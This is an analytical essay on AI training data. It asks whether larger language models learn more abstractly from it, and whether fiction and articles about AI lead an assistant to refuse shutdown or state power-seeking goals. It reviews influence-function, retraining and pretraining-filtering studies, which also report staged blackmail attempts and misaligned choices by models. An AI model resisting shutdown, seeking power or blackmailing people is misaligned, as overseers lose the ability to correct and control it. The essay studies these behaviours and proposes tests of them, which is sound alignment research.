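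Errors shared by all of one model's scores don't explain much of this gap. Such errors could raise correlations within a model, but scores for different factual questions had an average correlation of only 0.06 within the smaller model and 0.03 within the larger.

Ruis and colleagues connect the low correlation between the models to the 2023 finding that larger models draw on more abstract text. The low correlation shows that the same text influenced the two models differently, but not that the larger model's influential text was more abstract. The correlation could be just as low if the larger model relied more on text that shared words with the query. The study also did not compare two models of the same size. A second 7-billion-parameter model might also have correlated weakly with the first because of random differences between training runs.

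The passages give some evidence of a shift towards methods. Ruis and colleagues looked for passages that show how to calculate a slope, in formulas or program code. Such passages were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 problems in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger. They appeared 38 times in the smaller model's lists, with 18 different passages, and 51 times in the larger model's, with only 8 different passages, so the larger model relied repeatedly on a few explanations.

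The larger model's scores were also more alike across slope problems. For 138 of the 190 pairs of slope problems, the correlation was higher than any between a slope problem and another kind of question. In the smaller model, this was true of 120 pairs. Part of the similarity comes from how the models lay out their answers. The scores for two answers that differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.55 for another pair that had the same final result but different line breaks. If the larger model formats its answers more consistently, its scores will be more alike even without greater abstraction.

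Another of their measures shows no shift away from surface features. The researchers asked Command R+, a larger Cohere model, to label how the top 500 passages for each question related to it. For the slope problems, it used the label "superficial similarities" 2,222 times for the smaller model and 2,291 times for the larger. Between the smaller and larger models, labels for code that calculates the slope between two numbers fell from 1,633 to 1,150, while those for mathematics that calculates the slope of an equation rose from 2,921 to 3,745. These labels suggest that the two models' passages differ more in format than in depth, although they don't measure shared tokens.

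Ruis and colleagues also noticed seemingly irrelevant passages in the larger model's lists but none in the smaller's. For one slope problem, the larger model's top passage described a 1946 lunar eclipse visible from a Pacific island. In the 2023 crowdworker results, by contrast, the largest model had the fewest irrelevant sequences. Earlier researchers had found that influence functions for large models sometimes return unrelated passages with unusually large gradients. If such passages become more common as models grow, any rule that hides them will improve a large model's list more than a small one's.

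### What the models' factual sources can show

The results for factual questions are harder to compare because the larger model received more obscure questions, such as when the Beinecke Library opened. Ruis and colleagues found a passage containing the answer among the top 500 for 55 percent of the smaller model's factual questions and 30 percent of the larger's. They expected to find fewer answers to the more obscure questions, so the gap may not mean that larger models depend less on explicit statements of a fact.

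They also found passages in languages other than English that answered factual questions, eight times for the smaller model and four times for the larger. They noticed these passages only when a keyword happened to match, so they drew no conclusion from the difference, although it seems to conflict with the 2023 result that influence across languages grows with model size.

A passage can also influence a factual answer without stating the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues note that TrackStar, the method from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, is worse than keyword search at finding explicit statements. If the share of explicit statements fell as models grew, that would not be enough to show that larger models rely on more abstract text. Passages that mention the right names in another context could replace the explicit statements, and they would be no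 more abstract than the fact itself.

### Higher scores in a larger model

Ruis and colleagues found that influence was generally stronger in the larger model, even for the questions the two models shared. This seems to contradict the lower scores for Anthropic's largest model. One reason for the difference is that Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the answer's information content, which is its negative log-probability under the model, measured in nats. Less probable answers have higher information content, so their scores are divided by a larger number.

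If a passage scored 0.6 for an answer of 60 nats in a small model and 0.3 for the same answer at 30 nats in a large one, dividing by nats would give an influence of 0.01 per nat in both. The 2023 study does not report the information content of its answers, but this adjustment probably would not reverse its results. For the adjusted scores to be equal, the answer to the trade query would need 5.4 times as many nats in the smallest model as in the largest, and the answer to the parody query 27 times as many. The smallest model surely assigned these answers lower probability, but differences that large for the same text seem unlikely.

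Ruis and colleagues also compared a narrower range of model sizes. Their larger model was 5 times the size of their smaller one, while Anthropic's largest was 64 times the size of its smallest. On the bullet and Mount Doom queries, the highest scores in the Anthropic study rose between 810 million and 6.4 billion parameters, then fell sharply. The influence of a single passage therefore seems to have no simple relationship with model size. Ruis and colleagues suggest that influence is stronger in their larger model because it is more data-efficient, meaning that it learns more from each passage.

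### When researchers change the whole training set

Retraining experiments seem to conflict with the 2023 study. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that changes in training data generally affect small and large models in similar ways. The researchers trained models of different sizes on the same series of training distributions, each a different selection or mixture of text. They then measured the models' losses on several kinds of test text, including question-answering benchmarks and parts of the Pile, a large collection of pretraining text.

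In one comparison, the small model had 57 million parameters and the large one had 760 million, and the large one took 175 times as much computation to train. The two models' losses were highly correlated across training distributions, so a change in the data that helped the small model on a test tended to help the large one too. The strength of the correlation depended on the test and on the size of the smaller model.

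This result has an advantage over influence scores because the researchers actually trained the models on the changed data. It is also useful because developers could choose training data for large models by testing it on small ones, which are cheaper to train. These choices would often fail if larger models learned from entirely different kinds of text.

This result conflicts less with the 2023 study than it seems to, partly because the two studies used models of different sizes. The large model in this comparison has 760 million parameters, slightly fewer than the smallest of Anthropic's four. If models begin to favour thematic text only above that size, both models compared here would be too small to do so. The high correlation therefore can't show whether a 52-billion-parameter model would respond to data in the same way as an 810-million-parameter one.

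The experiments also changed entire training distributions, while an influence score concerns a single sequence. Two models can benefit equally from a collection of text but rely on different parts of it. For example, a collection might contain 1,000 stories about computers that face shutdown, half of which use the phrase "continue existing" while the other half express the same wish in different words. Each story in the first half might raise the log-probability of a refusal by 0.002 in a small model and have no effect on a large one, with the reverse true of the second half. If the effects add up, adding or removing the whole collection would change the log-probability by 1 in both models, even though no story influenced both.

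This would also explain why *Small-to-Large Generalization* found a high correlation between small and large models while Ruis and colleagues found almost none. The first study compares the combined effect of many texts on average loss over a test set, whereas the second compares millions of individual passages by their effect on one answer. Random variation and estimation errors would weaken the second correlation much more, because they partly cancel out when researchers add up the effects of many passages.

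Average loss is also a poor guide to how a model responds to the shutdown query. A test set contains many ordinary words that models of any size learn to predict from similar text. Two models could improve equally on the test set even if only one became more likely to plead for its life. A closer comparison would train models of several sizes with and without fiction about AI and measure how often each one refused to be shut down.

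### A test that isolates size

Ruis and colleagues focus on mathematics and facts, and *Small-to-Large Generalization* does not rank individual passages by their influence on an answer, so neither repeats the 2023 comparison. Outsiders can't reproduce the original experiment exactly, because they don't have Anthropic's models or training data. Ruis and colleagues also used proprietary pretraining data, although Cohere has published a later version of the 35-billion-parameter model.

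Repeating the study would require open models of at least four sizes, trained on the same public text, with several training runs at each size. Runs that differ only in their random seed would show how much the lists of influential passages vary when size stays the same. Researchers could also compare a small model with an earlier checkpoint of a larger one, chosen so that both predict text equally well. If their lists had the same balance of shared words and shared themes, predictive ability would explain the 2023 contrast better than the number of parameters.

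The next step should be to score the same set of passages in every model. For the shutdown query, the set could include fiction about AI, stories about people in danger, unrelated passages that contain "continue existing", and random text of the same length. If the fiction scored higher in larger models, that would show that they gain more from the theme. If its score stayed the same while scores fell for the passages that share the phrase, the fiction would reach the top only because the word matches had lost influence.

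## From influential text about AI to a model that applies it to itself

If researchers scored the same passages in every model, they might well find that fiction about AI has more influence on larger models. They still would not know whether a larger model applies the fiction to itself. Getting from the 2023 results to that conclusion takes five premises:

1. The passages at the top of the list raised the probability of the answer.
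2. In larger models, more of these passages are about AI.
3. The passages are influential because they are about AI, not because they involve survival, emotion or pleading.
4. The model uses them because it classes the assistant as an AI, not because it is continuing a familiar kind of scene.
5. The pattern continues in models above 52 billion parameters and survives the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

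Grosse and colleagues do not make this argument. They attribute the refusal to imitation and to learning from descriptions, neither of which requires the model to hold a view about itself. The conclusion depends on all five premises, so it can be doubtful even if each one looks likely. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33 percent.

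### How much of the influential text is about AI

The premise that the top passages raised the answer's probability has the most support, although it rests on estimates that Grosse and colleagues did not confirm by retraining. Only two of the answer's five sentences mention being shut down, so a passage might reach the top of the list by making "I enjoy living and learning" more likely, without affecting "I do not consent to being shut down". The answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so its influence score is also a sum, and researchers could compute a separate score for each sentence.

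The premise that larger models draw on more text about AI holds for the few answers that can be compared. For the shutdown query, Grosse and colleagues printed the ten most influential sequences for the smallest and largest models. None of the smallest model's ten features an AI. The closest is an article about automation, according to which jobs must find new niches "to continue existing". Four of the largest model's ten feature a talking machine: a household assistant that freezes its owner's bank cards for his own good, a script of replies for a chatbot, an online exchange with a machine intelligence from space, and the computer named Hal.

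It is unlikely that four of the ten passages were about AI by chance. When Tice and colleagues removed AI-related text from a large web corpus, their blocklist flagged 9.3 percent of the documents. If Anthropic's training data had a similar share, ten passages picked at random would include four or more about AI only about 1 percent of the time.

The contrast is sharper for the answers about making paperclips and wanting power. The largest model's top sequences for these were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from powerful AI. For the answer about power, the passage printed for the smallest model is about hacking servers for the video game Minecraft, and includes advice to defend yourself against "other hostile players". But both queries, like the one about shutdown, are about AI, so matching themes could explain this too.

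The largest model's list for the shutdown query also shares more wording with the assistant's answer than its reputation for science fiction suggests. In one story, an alien considers whether to let humanity "continue existing", the same phrase that links the smallest model's passages to the answer. A political commentary mentions "dependence on the continuation of" certain conflicts, while the assistant says its existence "depends on the continuation of this experiment". Another sequence argues that the law can't make people give up the use of their bodies without consent. Even in the Hal passage, the crew tell Hal they enjoy working with him and "will still be doing so" from far away, while the assistant says it enjoys living and would like to "continue doing so". These phrases may not explain the passages' influence, but they make it harder to treat the list as ten examples of a shared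 theme.

### The ship's computer and the dying man

The Hal passage comes from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010*. Hal, a spaceship's computer, is running the countdown to ignition, and the crew is about to leave the ship. Hal says he enjoys working with human beings, regrets that the crew can't stay, and asks for their reasons. One of the crew keeps his hand near a cutoff switch and thinks that Hal may be lonely. Hal does not refuse anything here. The passage and the assistant's answer both feature a machine that has feelings and that someone might switch off.

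The second-ranked passage is about a man in a desert, not a machine. He is too weak to crawl away from a snake and expects to die there. He decides to face his end, and does not plead or refuse either. Grosse and colleagues call this a striking example of abstract generalization, because the wish to avoid shutdown seems to come from a human's survival instinct. They estimated that "monster" and "anything to drink" were among the predicted words in the passage that mattered most, which fits the theme of survival.

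The high rank of the passage about a man shows that a passage need not be about AI to have a strong influence on the answer, though being about AI may still matter. The Hal passage combines a machine, a conversation, expressions of feeling and a possible shutdown, so comparing it with one passage about a man can't show how much each feature contributes.

The chatbot script is among the ten sequences that most raised the probability of the largest model saying that it enjoys living, even though it consists of stock replies such as "I have no fear" and "I am not yet capable of feeling hate". If the model simply adopted whatever its training text attributes to AI systems, the script should have made that answer less likely. The script may have raised the probability because it shows a machine answering questions about its feelings in the first person, whatever the answers are. In that case,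 its connection with AI mattered, but not because of the behaviour it attributes to AI.

The answer about power is better evidence that the subject of AI matters. In it, the assistant says it wants to survive, gain resources and defend itself. People want these things too, and the training data must include many texts about generals, tycoons and politicians who do. Yet almost all the texts on the largest model's list were articles about AI. The answer's mentions of becoming "super intelligent" and of threats from humans weaken this evidence, because they make the answer plainly about AI.

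Editing text in the way Grosse and colleagues suggest would provide a direct test. Researchers could write short scenes in four versions, in which the main character is either an AI or a human and the character's existence is either threatened or safe. They could then compute how much each version influences the refusal. The scores below are invented to show how to read the result.

| Main character | Faces an end | Is safe |
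|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Human | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Here, the threat adds 0.06 to the score and making the character an AI adds only 0.01, so the passages would be influential mainly because they are about survival. The opposite pattern would support the premise that AI is what matters. The test would take little compute, because each new scene needs only one more gradient.

The researchers should write new scenes, since a large model may have memorized Clarke's novel well enough that any change would be unexpected. They would need perhaps fifty, so that one badly written version could not decide the result. They could also edit the existing passages in the other direction, for instance by replacing the man in the desert with a robot whose battery is failing.

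The scores for internal directions in *Concept Influence* could serve as a second check if researchers first showed that the scores work for pretraining text.

### Classing the speaker as an AI

The largest model draws on stories about machines when it answers the shutdown prompt, even though the prompt never mentions an AI. This is the best evidence that it classes the assistant as one. The prompt labels the speakers as a human and an assistant, refers to an experiment, and asks for consent to "being shut down", and the model has to infer from these clues what kind of speaker the assistant is. For the answer about power, it also has to adapt text that contains no speech to copy. According to one influential article, a robot sent to fetch coffee would disable its own off switch. The assistant's answer states its goals in the first person, so the model seems to have applied a general statement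 about machines to this particular speaker.

Alternatively, the model may recognize a scene and continue it. In many novels and films, someone tells a machine that it will be shut down, and the machine often pleads. A model that has learned from them will write a plea because that is how such scenes go, just as it would write a confession near the end of a detective story. This also explains the dying man, since scenes of people facing death can teach a model what to write next. It also fits Grosse and colleagues' report that the assistant often played a misaligned AI and then added a disclaimer that this was unrealistic or unethical, which looks more like playing a part than stating a view of itself.

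An influence score can't decide between these explanations, and a small calculation shows why. The probability of a refusal is

P(refusal) = P(AI) × P(refusal | AI) + P(not AI) × P(refusal | not AI),

where P(AI) is the probability that the speaker is an AI, given the prompt, and P(refusal | AI) is the probability that such a speaker refuses. Models need not calculate this explicitly, but it separates the ways in which a text can help. Suppose that P(AI) is 0.8, and that an AI would refuse 10 percent of the time and a human 40 percent. The total is 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16.

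A story about a stubborn computer might raise an AI's chance of refusing from 10 to 15 percent, which makes the total chance of refusal 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20. Another text might leave both chances of refusing unchanged but make the assistant seem more human, so that P(AI) falls to two thirds. The total is again 0.20. Both texts would score about 0.22, although the first changes a belief about AI systems and the second makes the speaker seem less like an AI.

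For a model that only predicts text, imitating a character and applying statements to that character overlap more than they seem to. To continue a scene with a talking computer, the model has to keep track of the speaker being a computer, just as it would with a child or a doctor. In that sense, it already classes the speaker as an AI. The explanations differ in what the model can do with this classification. If the classification only helps it find similar scenes, the model will behave as fictional machines have behaved, but if the model can combine it with any statement about AI systems, it can also behave in ways that no story has portrayed.

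A still stronger claim is that the model knows the text comes from an AI whichever character is speaking. Such knowledge would do little to help a model predict human writing, because what the author wrote next does not depend on who is reading. Berglund and colleagues think that a model's picture of the world could eventually include which model it is, even if this did not improve its predictions. The shutdown answer is not evidence of such knowledge, because the assistant is itself an AI character.

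This distinction matters less once a model can act. If an assistant's output can send emails or run programs, a model playing the part of an AI that resists shutdown may actually resist shutdown, whether or not it has any concept of itself.

### Tests with human speakers and invented traits

The simplest proposal is to put the same request to a human. The prompt could describe a volunteer who depends on a machine that was part of an experiment, and ask whether the volunteer consents to switching it off. The volunteer's refusal would use nearly the same words as the assistant's. Researchers would then recompute the influence scores of the Hal passage, the passage about the dying man and the edited scenes. If these texts influenced both refusals equally, that would suggest that the theme of survival explains their influence.

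If AI stories helped only the assistant, that would support classification but not settle the question, because a story about a computer might do better just by sharing vocabulary with a conversation with a computer. Articles about AI have a similar problem, because they can make words such as "resources" and "survive" more likely in any text about AI. A further control would have an outsider, such as an engineer, explain that an AI would have the same goals. If an article raised the probability of the engineer's explanation as much as that of the assistant's own statement, the model would be responding to the topic rather than attributing the goals to the speaker.

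The most informative test would use a trait that no story contains. Researchers could invent one, such as AI systems asking for a written receipt before anyone switches them off. Some training texts would only describe this habit, as a manual or news report would. Others would only demonstrate it, in conversations where a machine asks for its receipt. The researchers would train copies of models of several sizes on one kind of text or the other. They would then have each model play an unnamed assistant and, separately, a human clerk, each told that their work is over.

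A model that had only learned scenes should ask for a receipt after the demonstrations but not after the descriptions. A model that applied statements about AI to the assistant should ask after both, but only when the speaker was an AI. If the difference between the assistant and the clerk grew with model size, it would support the claim about larger models much more directly than any list of influential passages can.

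### Acting on descriptions as models grow

Berglund and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They invented seven chatbots, including the German-speaking Pangolin and others that had to give a country's international calling code or the opposite of an adjective. The models learned about these chatbots only from descriptions.

After training on a single description repeated 300 times, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got at most 6 percent of the answers right, compared with 2 percent before this training. The researchers attributed the difference to noise. When they used 300 different wordings of each description instead, accuracy rose to 17 percent. A fact about AI systems that appears in many forms may therefore affect a model even if an extra copy of any one sentence does almost nothing. This is a reason not to rely on influence scores alone when testing descriptions.

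The researchers varied model size, using four GPT-3 models and two from Meta's LLaMA-1 family. They also added examples of three other chatbots doing what their descriptions said, to teach the models that such descriptions matter. With these examples, accuracy rose with size in both families. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions when asked, so the larger ones were better mainly at acting on what they had learned. But the smaller models were also worse at the tasks when the instructions were in the prompt, so part of the improvement came from greater skill at the tasks themselves.

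In a harder version, the prompt identified the chatbot only by the company that made it or by another alias. The model had to combine one document linking the alias to the chatbot with another describing what the chatbot did. A LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters achieved the best accuracy, 9 percent, outperforming the much larger GPT-3.

These results are the clearest evidence that larger models are better at acting on descriptions of AI. They are weaker evidence that a model works out that it is an AI, because every prompt specified which AI should reply. The models were not trained as assistants, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would persist after such training.

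Another experiment suggests how a description might outlast later training. The researchers used reinforcement learning to further train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that had already been trained on the chatbot descriptions, prompting it for a film review by Pangolin. A positive review earned a reward of up to 1 point, and a review in German earned 10 more. The model soon wrote in German 88 percent of the time. A version that had not been trained on the descriptions of Pangolin did not find the larger reward.

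After this training, the first model tended to use German even when the prompt named other chatbots. The description had led the model to try using German, and rewards then reinforced this behaviour until it no longer depended on the description. Fiction about AI could have a similar lasting effect if it leads a model to try something that later training rewards.

### Changing the text about AI in pretraining

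Tice and colleagues changed what models read about AI during pretraining. They tested the models on 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The prompts told each model that it was an AI. For about two thirds of the questions, the researchers generated thousands of documents in which AI systems faced similar choices. They kept the rest to check whether the effects carried over to new situations.

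The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last column is for the same models after training as assistants, with a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with similar documents | New questions | Similar documents, after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
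| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Removing text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices, even though text about people in danger stayed in the filtered data. This is evidence that the subject of AI matters, not just themes such as survival. Adding aligned examples had a much larger effect. Assistant training reduced the gap between the model trained with those examples and the one trained on ordinary web text from 36 to 25 percentage points.

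Adding documents about misaligned AI produced less consistent results. Documents mixed in throughout pretraining had a small effect on the related questions and none on the new ones. After assistant training, that model made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in later training. The increase in misaligned choices survived assistant training only when the documents were added near the end of pretraining.

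This timing also affects how to interpret the 2023 study, because influence scores describe small changes to a finished model, much like adding text at the end of training. The documents that Tice and colleagues added at the end raised the misaligned rate by 29 percentage points, while about ten times as much text spread throughout training raised it by 6. A high score for a story about a rebellious computer may therefore overstate the effect of such stories when they appeared early in training.

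Most of the main documents were dense accounts of how AI systems behave in particular situations. For comparison, the researchers used fiction instead in separate models, choosing stories with good AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The stories reduced misaligned choices far less than the main documents did. This might mean that descriptions affect models more than demonstrations do, but the main documents also matched the test questions more closely, and the stories contained a lot of plot and scenery. Tice and colleagues add that models of this size may be unable to generalize from everyday fiction to high-stakes decisions.

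Another set of stories featured a virtuous character identified only by a special token, a marker absent from ordinary text. Models trained on these stories made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model when the prompt identified them as this character. This suggests that a model can apply what it has read to whichever character it plays, and that this doesn't require a special connection with AI. The evidence is weak because the researchers had also removed text about AI from these models' training data, which by itself lowers the rate of misaligned choices.

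All the models had 6.9 billion parameters, and the researchers could not afford to repeat the training with different random seeds.

### Larger models and assistant training

Grosse and colleagues studied models of up to 52 billion parameters, and individual influence scores were smaller in the largest model. The remaining premise, that the pattern continues in larger models and survives assistant training, therefore needs other evidence. Tice and colleagues cite Ji and colleagues (2025) for evidence that larger models tend more strongly to revert to their pretrained behavior, but say it is unknown how model size affects interventions like their own.

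Earlier work had connected model size with statements about shutdown. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) reported that larger models more often stated goals such as acquiring resources and preserving their own goals. More training on human feedback also made models express a stronger wish to avoid being shut down. The study measured answers to written questions and did not identify which training text was responsible.

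Since then, researchers have also observed actions in staged tests, including blackmail attempts by Claude 4 models. If Kutasov and colleagues are right about the cause, expectations from pretraining can survive in a modern assistant, at least in situations that its later training did not cover. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, assistant training made the model pretrained on ordinary web text less likely to choose misaligned actions. Perez and colleagues found the opposite effect on stated wishes. The two studies used different training data and questions, and assistant training does not seem to have one fixed effect.

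Assistant training could also strengthen one of the premises and weaken another. Berglund and colleagues note that this training rewards a model for accurate statements about itself. An assistant that has learned to call itself an AI no longer has to infer this from clues in a prompt, which makes the premise about classification easier to accept. But the model also learns from this training how it should behave, so it has less reason to rely on how novels portray AI in general.

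Researchers could test the combined effect with Bao and colleagues' extended formula, which estimates how pretraining text influences a model after further training. They would estimate how much the same AI stories, human stories and descriptions influence the shutdown answer before and after assistant training, in models of several sizes. If the descriptions kept their influence on the assistant's refusal but not on a human's, and did so more strongly in the larger models, assistant training would have preserved the connection that the argument requires.
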